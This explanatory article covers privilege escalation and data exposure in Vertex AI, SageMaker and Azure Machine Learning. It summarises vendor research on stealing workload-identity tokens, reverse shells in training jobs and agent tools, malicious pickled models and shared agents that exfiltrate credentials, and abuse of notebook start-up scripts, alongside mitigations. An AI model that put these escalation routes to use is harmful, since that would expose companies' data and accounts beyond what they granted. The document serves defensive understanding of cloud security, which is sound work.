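# Privilege escalation and data exposure in Vertex AI, SageMaker and Azure Machine Learning

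## How managed machine learning platforms run customers' code

A managed machine learning platform is a cloud service that companies use to train, store and serve models on machines the provider operates. Examples are Google's Vertex AI, Amazon's SageMaker and Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning. Since about 2023, security researchers have shown several ways for a person with few or no rights on such a platform to gain more rights, read data, and copy or replace models. Most of these researchers work for companies that sell cloud security products. Many of their findings depend on the platforms' design, in which the platform runs code written by a customer, often under a different account from that of the person who submitted it.

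Google and Amazon have both renamed their machine learning platforms. Google launched Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform on April 22, 2026. Google's announcement, *Introducing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, powering the next wave of agents* (Gerstenhaber and Bachman, 2026), said that all Vertex AI services would from then on be available only as part of the new platform. The machine learning services changed mostly in name. For example, Vertex AI Model Registry became Agent Platform Model Registry, and Vertex AI Endpoints became Agent Platform Endpoints (Google Cloud, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, 2026). Security researchers still write "Vertex AI", which remains the clearest name for this part of the larger product. Amazon Web Services (AWS) now calls its platform Amazon SageMaker AI.

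### One model's path through a platform

Suppose a retailer wants to predict which of its customers will stop buying. It keeps its sales records in cloud storage that it controls. On Google and Amazon, this storage consists of buckets, which are named containers for files. Azure uses storage accounts, which a person or program can open with an account key, a signed link or an assigned role. According to the cloud security company Orca Security, Azure creates a storage account and a vault for passwords when someone sets up an Azure Machine Learning workspace, the shared area in which a team works. The storage account soon holds much more than training data. Surana's 2023 talk at the Black Hat security conference, *Uncovering Azure's Silent Threats*, listed notebooks, models, Python scripts and logs among its contents. Some of these files are programs that the platform will later run.

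A data scientist at the retailer first explores the records in a notebook, a web page for writing code and running it piece by piece on a cloud machine. In Azure that machine is a "compute instance", a virtual machine that Microsoft manages. It connects to a shared folder in the workspace's storage account, so the files stay there while the code runs on the virtual machine. The access that notebook code has depends on the platform and its settings. In Google's Colab Enterprise, a notebook with end-user credentials switched on has the same access as its user, according to Google Cloud's *Access control with IAM*. Azure's compute instances have single sign-on by default, and Orca Security found that code on such an instance could act as the person who created the instance. A SageMaker notebook runs under an execution role, a set of permissions that the customer attaches to it.

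The next step is a training job, which runs unattended. The retailer submits a container (a program packaged with everything it needs), specifies where the data is and where the result should go, and chooses the type and number of machines. The provider starts the machines and runs the container. On SageMaker, the retailer also names an execution role, which the platform uses to access the input files in S3, Amazon's storage service. To find out where Azure's jobs run, Surana opened a command line inside a training job and broke out of the container onto the underlying machine, a virtual machine in a subscription belonging to Microsoft. No other customer shared it, although a new job in the same workspace sometimes ran on a machine that an earlier job had used.

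The finished model goes into a model registry, a catalogue of models and their versions. In *Pickle in the Middle*, Hadad (2026) traced this step on Vertex AI for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Google's Python library first copies the model files into a staging bucket, normally in the customer's own project (the unit in which Google groups a customer's resources and permissions). The registry then records where the files are. Google Cloud controls who may do what through identity and access management (IAM). According to its *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, once a user registers a model, all other authorised users in the project can open, change and delete it.

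The retailer deploys the model to an endpoint, an address where its website can send a shopper's record and get back a prediction. On Vertex AI, a Google-managed account reads the model files from the bucket and loads them into a serving container on Google's side. That container runs under its own account, separate from the one used for training. Google Cloud promises only that this account can read the model files and advises customers not to rely on it for anything else. Customers cannot change its permissions, but they can replace it with their own account. On SageMaker, whoever creates the model passes an execution role along with it.

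### Workload identities

A job, notebook or model server runs under an account called its workload identity. On Google's platform, this identity's permissions determine what a job can reach, regardless of the permissions of the person who created the job. This arrangement makes practical sense because a job may still be running after its creator has logged off, and a served model answers requests from people who have no account on the platform.

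| | Vertex AI | SageMaker AI | Azure Machine Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload identity | Service account, by default one that Google manages | Execution role | Managed identity; on a compute instance with single sign-on, also its creator's account |
| Who sets it up | Google, automatically | The customer, usually starting from a policy that AWS wrote | Azure for a system-assigned identity, the customer for a user-assigned one |
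| Typical reach | For training code: stored files and BigQuery tables across the project | Files whose name or bucket name contains "sagemaker" or "aws-glue"; lists of files in other buckets | For the workspace's identity: the resource group around the workspace |
| How to narrow it | Attach a custom service account | Write a narrower policy | Switch off single sign-on and grant the managed identity few roles |

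Vertex AI runs training code by default under the Custom Code Service Agent, one of its several service agents. A service agent is a service account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can act in a customer's project. Google Cloud says that service agents' permissions can include read-only access to all stored files and all data in BigQuery, its data warehouse. The Custom Code Service Agent's role goes further, with permissions to create, change and delete files and to obtain credentials for other service accounts. Customers can limit this access by attaching a different service account to each job, but Google Cloud notes that batch predictions still use the service agent to reach storage and BigQuery.

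On SageMaker the customer creates the role, but AWS's console automatically attaches a ready-made policy named AmazonSageMakerFullAccess. AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles* calls the policy's permissions "fairly broad". A role with this policy can read and write stored files if the file or bucket name contains "sagemaker", but can only list other files. Anyone starting a job also needs separate permission to pass the role to it, and the role must name SageMaker as a service that may assume it.

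An Azure managed identity is either system-assigned and tied to one resource, or user-assigned, in which case the customer creates and attaches it. Orca Security, quoting Microsoft's documentation, reports that a workspace's system-assigned identity automatically receives the Contributor role for the resource group containing the workspace. A Contributor can change almost anything in the group but cannot grant rights to others. Single sign-on can give broader access, since the person who created a compute instance may well own the whole subscription.

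### How code obtains its identity

A program must prove its identity before a storage service will open a file for it. The customer could put a secret key in the program, but then anyone who copied the program would also have the key. Cloud providers avoid this with a metadata service, an address that works only from inside the cloud machine. Code running there sends a request to the address and receives an access token, a short-lived credential that lets its holder act as the workload identity. The code needs no password because running on the machine is sufficient proof of identity.

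In Google Cloud's example, the response contains the token, a lifetime of 3,599 seconds (just under an hour) and the word "Bearer". A service accepts a bearer token from whoever presents it. Any code on the machine can obtain the token, including code that an intruder has slipped in, and the intruder can usually use it from another computer until it expires. This is why so many attacks on these platforms begin with getting a few lines of code to run somewhere.

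On Google Cloud, an identity's roles determine what its token can do, and the token's scopes determine which services will accept it. Both must allow an action. For example, if an identity's roles cover storage and BigQuery, a token with only a storage scope can open its files but not its tables. Google Cloud explains that the broadest scope for its cloud services, cloud-platform, covers all of them, provided that the identity's permissions also allow the access. With that scope, only the roles limit access, so a generous role on a default identity matters a good deal. Google's services outside the cloud business need separate scopes.

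Amazon and Microsoft use the same basic idea, but with differences that can surprise customers. Orca Security found that code on an Azure compute instance received a token for the managed identity only if its request specified that identity; otherwise, it received a token for the person who owned the instance.

### Tenant projects

Google runs part of this outside the customer's project, in tenant projects. Google Cloud defines these as projects that Google owns and uses to host a managed service's resources for a single customer. Separate tenant projects are meant to keep customers' data apart. According to Hadad, tenant projects on Vertex AI hold containers, service accounts and clusters of machines. A model server therefore runs the customer's code in a project that Google owns, alongside identities that Google created. This interests researchers because code that escapes its intended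 limits there may reach Google's own resources, and possibly get back into the customer's project with more rights than it started with.

### Why loading a model can run code

Someone can sometimes get code onto a model server without permission to deploy anything. Many Python models are saved in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, either directly or through the Joblib library. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can make Python call a particular function with particular inputs. In a legitimate model file, the function reassembles the model, but whoever controls the file can instead name a function that runs commands of their choosing.

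Python carries out the instructions while it loads the file. Hadad stresses that this happens before the server validates the object, so checking whether it is a proper model can't stop the instructions from running. Python's developers have long warned about this behavior. On a managed platform, a person who can overwrite a model file in a bucket may therefore be able to run code on the machine that serves the model. That code can then request a token from the metadata service, as any other code on the machine can.

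### Privilege escalation and the confused deputy

Privilege escalation means gaining permissions that one was not granted. On these platforms, it usually happens when a person makes a more privileged identity act on their behalf. This can take little effort.

An analyst at the retailer has permission to start training jobs but not to open the bucket that holds the payroll. Training jobs in her project run under a workload identity that can read every bucket. She submits a "training" script that opens the payroll file and copies it into the job's results folder, which she is allowed to read. The storage service checks the job's identity, which has access to the payroll, and allows the read. A few minutes later, the analyst can open the copy and see everyone's salary.

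The analyst did not steal a password, and every check worked as designed. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a trusted service uses its own rights on behalf of someone who has fewer. The retailer could stop the analyst by giving the job's identity access to fewer buckets, or by controlling who may start jobs under that identity. AWS supports the second approach with a separate permission for passing a role. With Google's default identity, a user needs only permission to create the job. In its description of the Custom Code role, Google Cloud calls the permission to create custom jobs "highly privileged" and says that it effectively grants editor-level access to other services in the project, such as storage and BigQuery.

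Whether the analyst has exploited a flaw is debatable. An administrator who had read Google's description would know that permission to start training jobs also lets the analyst read the payroll, and could withhold that permission. Other administrators would probably assume that it only lets the analyst start training jobs.

### Who is responsible

Cloud providers split security duties with their customers under what they call the shared responsibility model. Broadly, the provider secures the machines and software that make up the service, and the customer secures its own data and code and decides who can access them.

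This division is hard to apply when the provider creates the identity and the customer supplies the code. Under Vertex AI's default settings, Google would have created the identity that read the payroll and chosen its role. The retailer would have let the analyst start jobs, and she would have supplied the script. Google could fairly say that the customer is responsible for access and that its documentation accurately describes the permission. The retailer could answer that it never decided to let training jobs read the payroll.

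Orca Security, which sells tools for finding such weaknesses, reported that someone with access only to an Azure Machine Learning workspace's storage account could get code to run on the workspace's machines. Microsoft replied that this was intended, because it treats access to that storage account as equivalent to access to the compute instance. Customers are therefore responsible for protecting the storage as carefully as the machine. Orca objected that the escalation worked in default, supported setups, and that with a suitable managed identity its code had opened a key vault outside the workspace.

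## How code in Vertex AI obtained the platform's own permissions

Between November 2024 and March 2026, two security companies published three reports on Vertex AI in which a customer's code obtains a service agent's token from the metadata service and acts as that agent. The researchers only had to get code running on the right machine, and in one case they could open a command line there from Google's web console.

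Palo Alto Networks and XM Cyber sell tools that look for excessive permissions, so they benefit when customers worry about such permissions. But the permissions they reported largely match Google's published lists. The two companies disagree with Google mostly about whether those permissions amount to a flaw.

### Reading a project's data from a custom training job

A custom job is a training job that runs code the customer wrote. Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024, traced such a job through Vertex AI Pipelines, a feature that links the steps of tuning a model. It found that the work was spread across three tenant projects, one for tuning, one for running the custom job and one for serving the finished model.

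To look around inside a running job, the researchers built a container that opened a reverse shell, a connection back to them that gave them a command line. They could also have written commands into the job's specification. Both methods were allowed, because custom jobs are meant to run whatever the customer supplies.

The command line ran as the Custom Code Service Agent. With the credentials they collected from the metadata service, the researchers could create buckets, read, write to or delete any bucket in the project, read every BigQuery table and list all the service accounts. To start, they needed only the permission to create custom jobs (aiplatform.customJobs.create). The retailer's analyst used the same permission to copy a single payroll file. With an interactive command line, she could have searched the whole project for other files to take, or deleted the sales records the company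 uses to train its models.

The service agent's permission to obtain credentials for other service accounts could be worse than its access to files, because an intruder might use it to switch to an account with broader rights. Unit 42 did not report trying this.

Through the job, the researchers also extracted the script that sets up the virtual machine and found details of internal repositories where Google keeps container images. They used these details to download images that their original account had no permission to fetch. They couldn't tell how serious this was, because Google grants permissions on these images for a whole repository at a time.

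According to Unit 42, Google fixed this flaw and another that let one deployed model copy others. Neither Unit 42 nor SC Media, which also reported the fixes, described what Google had changed. Google evidently did not remove the service agent's main permissions, because in July 2026 Google Cloud still listed the agent's role as able to create and delete buckets, read and change BigQuery tables, list service accounts and obtain tokens for them. The fixes may have closed off the internal images or restricted the job's token. A person who can create custom jobs can probably still read the project's data, since Google warns that the permission to create them is "highly privileged".

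### Changing a tool in a deployed agent

Vertex AI also runs AI agents through a service called Agent Engine. An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which functions, known as tools, to call to answer a request. A travel assistant, for instance, might have one tool that converts currencies and another that searches for flights. Each tool is ordinary code that runs on a machine Google calls a reasoning engine.

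*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), published through XM Cyber, showed that an attacker could open a reverse shell by changing such a tool. The researchers followed the example in Google's tutorial for its Agent Development Kit, a framework for writing agents. This process saves the agent's code in pickle format and uploads it to a staging bucket before deployment. They hid the shell in a currency conversion tool and updated the agent. The shell opened only when someone asked a question that made the agent call the tool. An attacker could ask that question or wait for an ordinary user to do so.

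The code then ran as the Reasoning Engine Service Agent. This account has a narrower role than the Custom Code Service Agent. It can read stored files but not change them, and its role includes no access to BigQuery. But it can read every chat session and all the memories that agents keep. Its role also covers creating, changing and deleting memories, so an intruder could probably plant false ones.

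A developer who deploys an agent this way normally needs permission to write to the staging bucket. Shparaga and Hasson looked for the smallest set of permissions that would work and found that Agent Engine accepted a public bucket belonging to any account. An attacker therefore needed no storage permissions in the victim's project. This strengthens the case for calling the attack privilege escalation, because an attacker who already held broad storage rights would gain little by reading files through the service agent.

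### A root shell for read-only users

Shparaga and Hasson's other finding concerned Ray, a library for spreading a program over many machines. When a customer creates a Ray cluster on Vertex AI, Google attaches the Custom Code Service Agent to the head node, the machine that coordinates the others. Unit 42 had taken over the same service agent in 2024. By September 2025, Google Cloud had documented in its setup instructions that code on a Ray cluster authenticates to services such as BigQuery as this service agent.

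Shparaga and Hasson were surprised that a user with permission only to list and view clusters could get onto the head node. The cluster's page in Google's web console linked to an interactive shell with root access, which means complete control of the machine. From there, the user could request the service agent's token. Both permissions belong to the Vertex AI Viewer role, which Google describes as giving access to view resources.

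| | Agent Engine | Ray on Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting permissions | Update a reasoning engine (aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update) | List and view persistent resources (aiplatform.persistentResources.list and .get), both in the Viewer role |
| Other conditions | Someone triggers the altered tool | The project already has a Ray cluster |
| Service agent obtained | Reasoning Engine Service Agent | Custom Code Service Agent |
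| Gains | Chat sessions, agents' memories and stored files | Root on the head node; read and write access to buckets, logs and BigQuery |
| Limit | Read-only access to storage | The token's scopes blocked identity operations |

The Ray token's limited scopes prevented a much larger escalation. The service agent's role included permissions over other service accounts, which a Viewer might have used to move to an account that could change the whole project. Shparaga and Hasson tested the token and found that its scopes did not cover those operations.

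Unit 42 did not report whether the token from its custom job had the same limit, so it is unclear whether Google introduced the limit as part of the 2024 fixes. Even with the limit, a person who can write to buckets might reach another account by replacing a pickle file that a program running under that account later loads. Shparaga and Hasson did not describe testing this.

Google told the researchers that both services were "working as intended" but passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. The researchers advised customers to review who holds the Viewer role, give the two cluster permissions only to people who need the machines, and restrict who may update agents.

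Two months later, on March 12, 2026, Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM* still listed both permissions under the Viewer role. The list doesn't show whether the console still offered the shell, which Google could have removed without changing the role.

### What a deployed agent could read

Unit 42's *Double Agents* (March 2026) returned to the Reasoning Engine Service Agent. The researchers deployed their own agent with a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service. Any call to the agent triggered the tool, and the reply contained the token. They then used the token outside the agent to explore the customer's project and parts of Google's infrastructure.

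Unlike XM Cyber, Unit 42 was concerned about an attacker who writes an agent for other people to deploy. Developers share ready-made agents, and a company might deploy one that does its advertised job but also sends its own credentials to the attacker. The attacker would need no permissions in the company's project, because an authorised employee would deploy the agent. Unit 42 played both the attacker and the company in a controlled environment, so its test showed what a malicious agent could reach but not how easily someone could persuade a company to install one.

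The token let the researchers list and read the files in every bucket in the customer's project. The agent could therefore have opened the retailer's payroll even if its only task was to answer questions about delivery times. XM Cyber had described the same storage access two months earlier.

Unit 42 also found the name of a private Google registry, a store of container images, in the deployment logs. Ordinary customer accounts could not open it, but the service agent could, which let the researchers download images that make up the reasoning engine. They could also list the contents of restricted repositories, and so learned of images they had not known about.

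The same token gave the researchers access to buckets in the tenant project that hosted the agent. The files included the agent's pickled code, a list of the software it needed and an archive with Google's instructions for building the agent's container. The instructions named internal Google projects and a restricted bucket. The researchers tried to open that bucket, but Google's access controls blocked them.

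They also loaded the pickled code in an isolated environment and found more of Google's source code there. They warned that someone who could change this file, not just read it, might run code inside the agent each time it loaded, but they did not test this.

Access to Google's images exposed its code, which an attacker could study for further weaknesses, but did not by itself expose other customers' data. Changing an image that Google then used to run other customers' agents would have been much more serious. Google told Unit 42 that its controls prevent the service agent from altering production images. Unit 42 accepted this after discussing it with Google's security team, and did not describe an independent test.

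The token also had scopes for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, which are part of Google Workspace. Customers could not edit these scopes. But an agent would also have needed permission to use Workspace data, which the service agent did not have by default, so Unit 42 did not show that a deployed agent could read a company's email. It objected to the scopes because they would not block access if someone later made a mistake with permissions. On the Ray cluster, by contrast, narrow scopes had limited what an overly broad role could do.

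### Google's response to *Double Agents*

Google revised its documentation in response to Unit 42's research. It also recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own service account, which Unit 42 calls Bring Your Own Service Account. Google also changed how the Agent Development Kit deploys agents, so the code in Unit 42's report may no longer work. Unit 42 did not report any reduction in the service agent's permissions.

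Google Cloud probably published the revised explanation before the report came out. It had published its explanation of workload identities by March 12. In the July version, Google Cloud also warned that anyone with permission to create a reasoning engine can read the project's stored files.

That warning is useful, but an administrator could easily miss it because it appears in the description of one role in a very long list. A shorter table on the same page lists the platform's service agents and their uses but omits the Reasoning Engine Service Agent. The warning also mentions only the permission to create an agent, although XM Cyber obtained the same access with permission to update one.

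### Replacing the default account

A customer that uses its own service account decides what the agent can access. The retailer could create an account that can read only the bucket with its delivery records and attach it to the delivery agent. Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* explains that an agent can use everything its account can, so a malicious agent could still leak the delivery records, but it couldn't access the payroll.

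Customers may not always have had this choice. In an undated reply to *Credential error during agent builder deployment*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a contributor wrote that they could not yet specify a different account for Agent Engine. A forum reply is weak evidence of what the product supported. By June 2026, Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* explained how to specify one.

For training jobs, Google Cloud suggests custom accounts when many users start jobs in one project but each user's jobs should have access only to certain data. The main drawback is the work of deciding what access each job needs. Google Cloud also allows only 20 custom accounts per project, region and service, so a company with 50 data scientists could not give each a separate account for training in the same project and region.

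Google Cloud lets a customer set one custom account for all the machines in a Ray cluster. Google Cloud's *Create a Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* lists the setting among the advanced options, so a customer in a hurry may miss it. A custom account would reduce what an intruder could gain from the head node. But if the console still offered a shell, a Viewer could still get onto the machine and act as the custom account.

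Google's VPC Service Controls can also help. They confine data to an approved network boundary and block a deployed agent's access to the public internet, so a reverse shell like XM Cyber's would probably fail to connect. A malicious tool could still read files that the agent's account can open and include their contents in its answers, so the choice of account remains important.

### An identity for each agent

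All the agents in a project also share the default service agent. If an administrator gives the service agent an extra permission that one agent needs, the others receive it too. Google's newer alternative, agent identity, gives each agent its own account.

Agent identity existed before any of the 2026 reports, but in November 2025 Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* recommended it for test environments only. Google later announced in *What's new in IAM* that agent identity was generally available for Agent Runtime, its current name for the service that hosts agents.

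An agent with its own identity starts with few permissions. It can write logs, call models and use its own sessions, memories and sandboxes (isolated spaces for running code). It can't read the project's buckets unless someone grants that access. If Unit 42's agent had run under such an identity, its token would not have given access to the customer's files.

Google also protects each token against theft by tying it to a certificate in the agent's runtime environment, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*. If someone copies the token to another computer, Google's services reject it. This protection is meant to stop anyone from using a token outside the agent, as Unit 42 did. Customers can switch it off for unusual cases in which agents must share tokens, but Google strongly discourages this.

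However, a malicious tool runs inside the agent's environment and can use the token from there. If an administrator has allowed the agent to read a bucket, the tool can read it too. The protection therefore makes stolen tokens much less useful but does not make it safe to install untrusted code. Nor does it stop someone with permission to update the agent from replacing its code and using whatever access the customer has given it.

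In June 2026, Google recommended agent identity, but agents still ran as the Reasoning Engine Service Agent by default. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* listed the same default in August, and in September customers still had to request an agent identity when they created an agent. According to Google's June instructions, custom training jobs also still ran as the Custom Code Service Agent unless the customer specified another account.

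### What someone who can deploy code already holds

Google can reasonably argue that most of this behavior is intended. Anyone allowed to run any program on a machine can use whatever that machine can access, and a training service would be hard to build without letting customers run programs.

For some users, the service agent adds little access beyond what they already have. Google instructs developers who deploy an agent through a staging bucket to ask for the Storage Admin role on the project. A developer with that role could already open every bucket, so reading the files through the agent would not be an escalation. Attackers also did not always need the service agent to read the conversations that XM Cyber reached, because in March 2026 anyone with the Viewer role could read agents' sessions and memories directly.

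But Google's roles also let companies separate the right to run models from the right to read data. The administrator role for Agent Platform gives full access to the platform's own resources but no permission to open buckets or BigQuery tables. An administrator could still start a custom job and read the payroll as the Custom Code Service Agent, so a company that granted this role could expose its payroll without realizing it.

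Google's treatment of custom accounts further weakens its argument. To deploy an agent under a custom account, a developer must hold the Service Account User role on that account, so someone has to approve the developer's use of it even if it can read only one bucket. A developer needs no such role to deploy an agent under the default service agent, even though that account can read every bucket.

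The custom-job and Agent Engine findings are best understood as dangerous defaults. Google has documented much of the behaviour, and a careful customer can avoid it. Access to Google's private images is different, because no customer needs it to train a model or run an agent. Google fixed the 2024 case, but Unit 42 again downloaded restricted images in research published in 2026, this time through a different service agent.

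The Viewer case is harder to defend because nobody has given the Viewer permission to run code; both permissions involved are for listing and viewing. An administrator might assign that role to an auditor, or to a manager who wants to see which models are in use. Google's note about Ray identifies the account that code on a cluster uses, but an administrator reading it would not expect a Viewer to be able to run code there, much less as root.

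The outcome also contradicts the purpose of the Viewer role. XM Cyber found that, on a project with a Ray cluster and the default account, a Viewer could change stored files and BigQuery data. Google said the behaviour was intended. It could prevent the escalation by requiring a separate permission to open a shell on the head node, without reducing the service agent's role.

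## How SageMaker users can act with a more powerful role

On SageMaker, the analyst who wanted to see the payroll would also need permission to pass her job a role that can open it (iam:PassRole). She wouldn't need this extra permission to use Google's default service agent. AWS requires this permission for 17 kinds of request, including those that create notebooks, training jobs and models.

The payroll's safety still depends on the company's rules about which roles people can pass, and AWS's ready-made policy lets anyone who has it pass any role that SageMaker can use. AWS also checks for permission to pass a role only when someone assigns the role, so a person who can change the code on a machine that already has it can avoid the check.

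### Creating a notebook under a stronger role

In 2018, Spencer Gietzen of Rhino Security Labs, a penetration testing firm, listed 21 ways to gain permissions in AWS, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025). Rhino later added three more, two of which used SageMaker notebooks, in the second part of its *AWS IAM Privilege Escalation*.

In the simpler case, the attacker finds a role that SageMaker can assume and that has more permissions than their own. They create a notebook instance, a cloud machine that runs notebooks, and name the stronger role in the request. They then ask AWS for a signed web address that opens the notebook in a browser. The notebook's page includes a command line, where commands run with the stronger role's permissions. The attacker can also copy the role's credentials from the metadata service.

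What an attacker gains depends entirely on the role, and could be anything from nothing to administrator access to the whole account. The same approach works with jobs. Elastic's detection rule *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal* covers training jobs, processing jobs and pipelines as well as notebooks.

Rhino's other method doesn't require permission to pass a role. If a notebook instance with a strong role is already running, the attacker can request a signed URL for it and open its command line.

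Rhino did not consider these methods vulnerabilities in AWS, because customers decide who gets which permissions. That is fair if an administrator has written a policy that lets everyone pass every role, but many administrators use AmazonSageMakerFullAccess, which AWS's console attaches to new execution roles. AWS says this policy lets its holder pass any role in the account to SageMaker. For three other services, including the data-processing service AWS Glue, the holder can use it to pass only roles with "AmazonSageMaker" in their names.

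An administrator role is still out of reach if it does not name SageMaker as a service that may assume it.

### Moving between SageMaker domains

A company can divide its SageMaker users into domains, each with its own storage and settings. The retailer might have one domain for marketing and another for human resources. If it creates them through AWS's quick setup, each domain gets its own execution role, which helps keep the two teams' data apart.

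Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Amazon SageMaker* (2024) described a way around this separation. Code in a marketing notebook lists the roles in the account, creates a notebook instance under the human resources role, and requests a signed URL to open it. The AmazonSageMakerFullAccess policy grants every permission the code needs. It restricts changes to domains, user profiles and other parts of SageMaker Studio, the newer working environment, but not to notebook instances.

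Palo Alto Networks called this "domain hopping". It is Rhino's older method, but it no longer depends on a mistake in a customer-written policy.

The researchers also took over an entire test account from a notebook, under narrower conditions. The notebook's role had an additional AWS policy for building pipelines, which let them create a function in Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs, and pass it any role that Lambda may assume. The setup process for Databricks, a data platform, had also left a role in the account with full control over IAM. Their function used that role to create another one that anyone in the account could assume. The same takeover would not work in an account that lacked either the extra policy or a role of that kind.

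In a message published with the research, Amazon said that customers can avoid these problems by following its guidance. Palo Alto Networks agreed that the quick setup is not recommended for enterprise production. AWS (2023) announced separate setup processes for individuals and organisations. It gave individuals preset full-access roles and a public internet connection, and offered organisations finer control. It also acknowledged that many administrators "aren't aware of the best practices and common pitfalls".

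A team that starts with one data scientist and the quick setup may never redo it. In June 2026, quick setup still created a role with AmazonSageMakerFullAccess attached, according to AWS's *Use quick setup for Amazon SageMaker AI*.

### Changing the start-up script of an existing notebook

Suppose the retailer has fixed all this, so the analyst can pass only a weak role and cannot request a signed address for anyone else's notebook. But she is one of several people allowed to manage the company's notebook instances, and the payroll team has an instance whose role can read the payroll.

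In December 2025, Grzelak showed in *Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles* how such a person could still use the payroll role. His method relies on a lifecycle configuration, a set of scripts that run when someone creates or starts a notebook instance. Companies use these scripts to install software or set up the network. AWS limits each script to 16,384 characters and five minutes of running time, which is enough to copy a few files.

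The analyst first stops the payroll notebook, because AWS doesn't allow changes to it while it is running. She then creates a lifecycle configuration containing her own code, attaches it to the notebook and restarts the notebook. Her script runs as root, with the permissions of the notebook's role. Without her ever opening the notebook, the script copies the payroll to a place she can read or sends her the role's credentials.

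AWS does not check whether she may pass the payroll role, because she has not assigned it to anything. The request that attaches the script can also change a notebook's role, which would require permission to pass the new one, but changing only the script leaves the existing role in place. Grzelak explains that AWS checks this permission when someone sets the role, but not again when someone later changes the code that will use it.

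His harmless test script looked up the identity it was running under and sent it to a web address. In 2016 he had found a similar method for ordinary virtual machines on AWS, which can also run a script when they start. He thought the notebook method would also work in SageMaker Studio but did not demonstrate it.

| | Create a notebook | Open an existing notebook | Change its start-up script |
|---|---|---|---|
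| SageMaker permissions | CreateNotebookInstance, CreatePresignedNotebookInstanceUrl | CreatePresignedNotebookInstanceUrl | StopNotebookInstance, CreateNotebookInstanceLifecycleConfig, UpdateNotebookInstance, StartNotebookInstance |
| Permission to pass a role | Yes | No | No |
| What must already exist | A stronger role that SageMaker may assume | A running notebook with a stronger role | A notebook with a stronger role |

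AmazonSageMakerFullAccess includes all the permissions in this table. A person with that policy has little need for Grzelak's method, since they can create a new notebook under the payroll role. The method matters more to companies that have carefully restricted role passing and believe this is enough.

Automated checks may not detect this kind of privilege escalation. Datadog Security Labs, whose parent company sells security software, collected 65 ways to gain permissions across AWS and found that the open-source tools it evaluated missed 27 of them.

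### AWS's warnings about start-up scripts

AWS's *Control root access to a SageMaker notebook instance* now warns that anyone who can create or change lifecycle configurations and manage notebook instances can run code with the execution role's credentials. It recommends giving these permissions only to trusted administrators, keeping roles narrow, reviewing the configuration scripts' logs and requiring approval for changes in production. AWS's *Customization of a SageMaker notebook instance using an LCC script* has a similar warning.

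The warning is fairly new in at least one part of AWS's documentation, the programming reference entry for editing these scripts (*update_notebook_instance_lifecycle_config*). The entry did not include it in May 2024. By March 2026, AWS had added that the scripts run as root with the role's privileges and that customers should let only trusted people edit them. Grzelak's article appeared between those dates, but AWS may have made the change first.

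The attack is easier when several notebooks share a lifecycle configuration, because an edit to the shared script affects all of them the next time they start. Someone who can edit the script doesn't need to stop or update any notebook and can simply wait for users to restart them.

Grzelak reported his finding to AWS but published no reply from the company. He was not sure whether to call it a vulnerability and thought it was more of an unfortunate side effect of the platform's design. AWS's advice is consistent with that view, since it leaves customers to control who can change the scripts.

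### A malicious model and the default storage role

The quick setup used to give SageMaker roles much more access to files than AmazonSageMakerFullAccess does. AWS generated a second policy that let the role list, read and write files in every S3 bucket in the account.

SentinelOne's *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI* tested what this meant for a notebook. The researchers downloaded files belonging to another SageMaker domain. They also downloaded state files for Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud systems, from a bucket they labelled as sensitive and in production. These state files describe a company's systems in detail and can contain passwords.

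The write permission was probably more dangerous. Many AWS services keep their scripts and templates in S3, so someone who can overwrite these files may be able to run code in another service under another role. In 2025, Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* demonstrated the first part of such an attack with a model from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

The model came with a Python file containing functions for loading the model and making predictions, which SageMaker's model server calls automatically. When a user deployed the model, the loading function searched the account for buckets where AWS Glue keeps its scripts. It then added code to those scripts to steal a Glue job's credentials the next time the job ran. AWS's logs showed that the function had altered files in every such bucket in the account.

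SageMaker ran the file even though the user in the demonstration had turned off a setting called trust_remote_code. Aqua Security explains that the setting applies only to Hugging Face's own library for loading models.

The attacker relied on an authorised user to deploy the model, as with the ready-made agents that Unit 42 studied on Vertex AI. Aqua did not measure how often users would do so.

Aqua also described how an attacker might then take over the account. CloudFormation, AWS's service for creating resources from templates, keeps some templates in S3, so an attacker could add an administrator role to one and wait for someone with sufficient rights to deploy it. Aqua found similarly broad default roles in Glue and in EMR, AWS's service for large-scale data processing. The open-source version of Ray, the library behind the Vertex AI clusters, also created a role on AWS with full access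 to S3. Aqua reported this to the Ray project but had received no reply by the time it published.

### What AWS changed, and the roles it left alone

AWS reduced the storage permissions that SageMaker's setup gives to new roles. It made similar changes for Glue and EMR, and emailed affected customers to say they needed to narrow their existing roles. AWS told Aqua that SageMaker and the other services were "operating as expected", but also that it had resolved the issue by changing the default policies.

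SentinelOne confirmed that only new roles received the narrower policy and that customers had to adjust older ones by hand. AWS may have wanted to avoid breaking notebooks that relied on the wider access. A company that set up SageMaker in 2023 and overlooked the email could still have a role that can read and overwrite its whole file store.

For new roles, the change probably didn't block the attack that Aqua demonstrated. AmazonSageMakerFullAccess still lets a role read, write and delete files in buckets with "aws-glue" in their names, and the buckets that Aqua's model altered have names beginning with "aws-glue-assets". But the narrower role should protect CloudFormation templates and most other files outside SageMaker and Glue.

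AWS is unlikely to solve this by narrowing the shared policy. It states that its services do not remove permissions from the policies it manages, so that updates won't break customers' existing access. AWS would have to attach a different policy to new roles instead.

SentinelOne found other useful things within reach of a default notebook role, all through AmazonSageMakerFullAccess:

- **Stored secrets.** The role could list every secret in AWS Secrets Manager and read those with a SageMaker prefix or tag. In the test, AWS blocked access to a Terraform key, but the researchers read an API key labelled for another domain and a set of database credentials.
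- **Application accounts.** The role could create users in Amazon Cognito, which manages sign-ins for customers' applications, and add them to groups. The researchers added a new user to an administrators' group in their test application and signed in with its rights.
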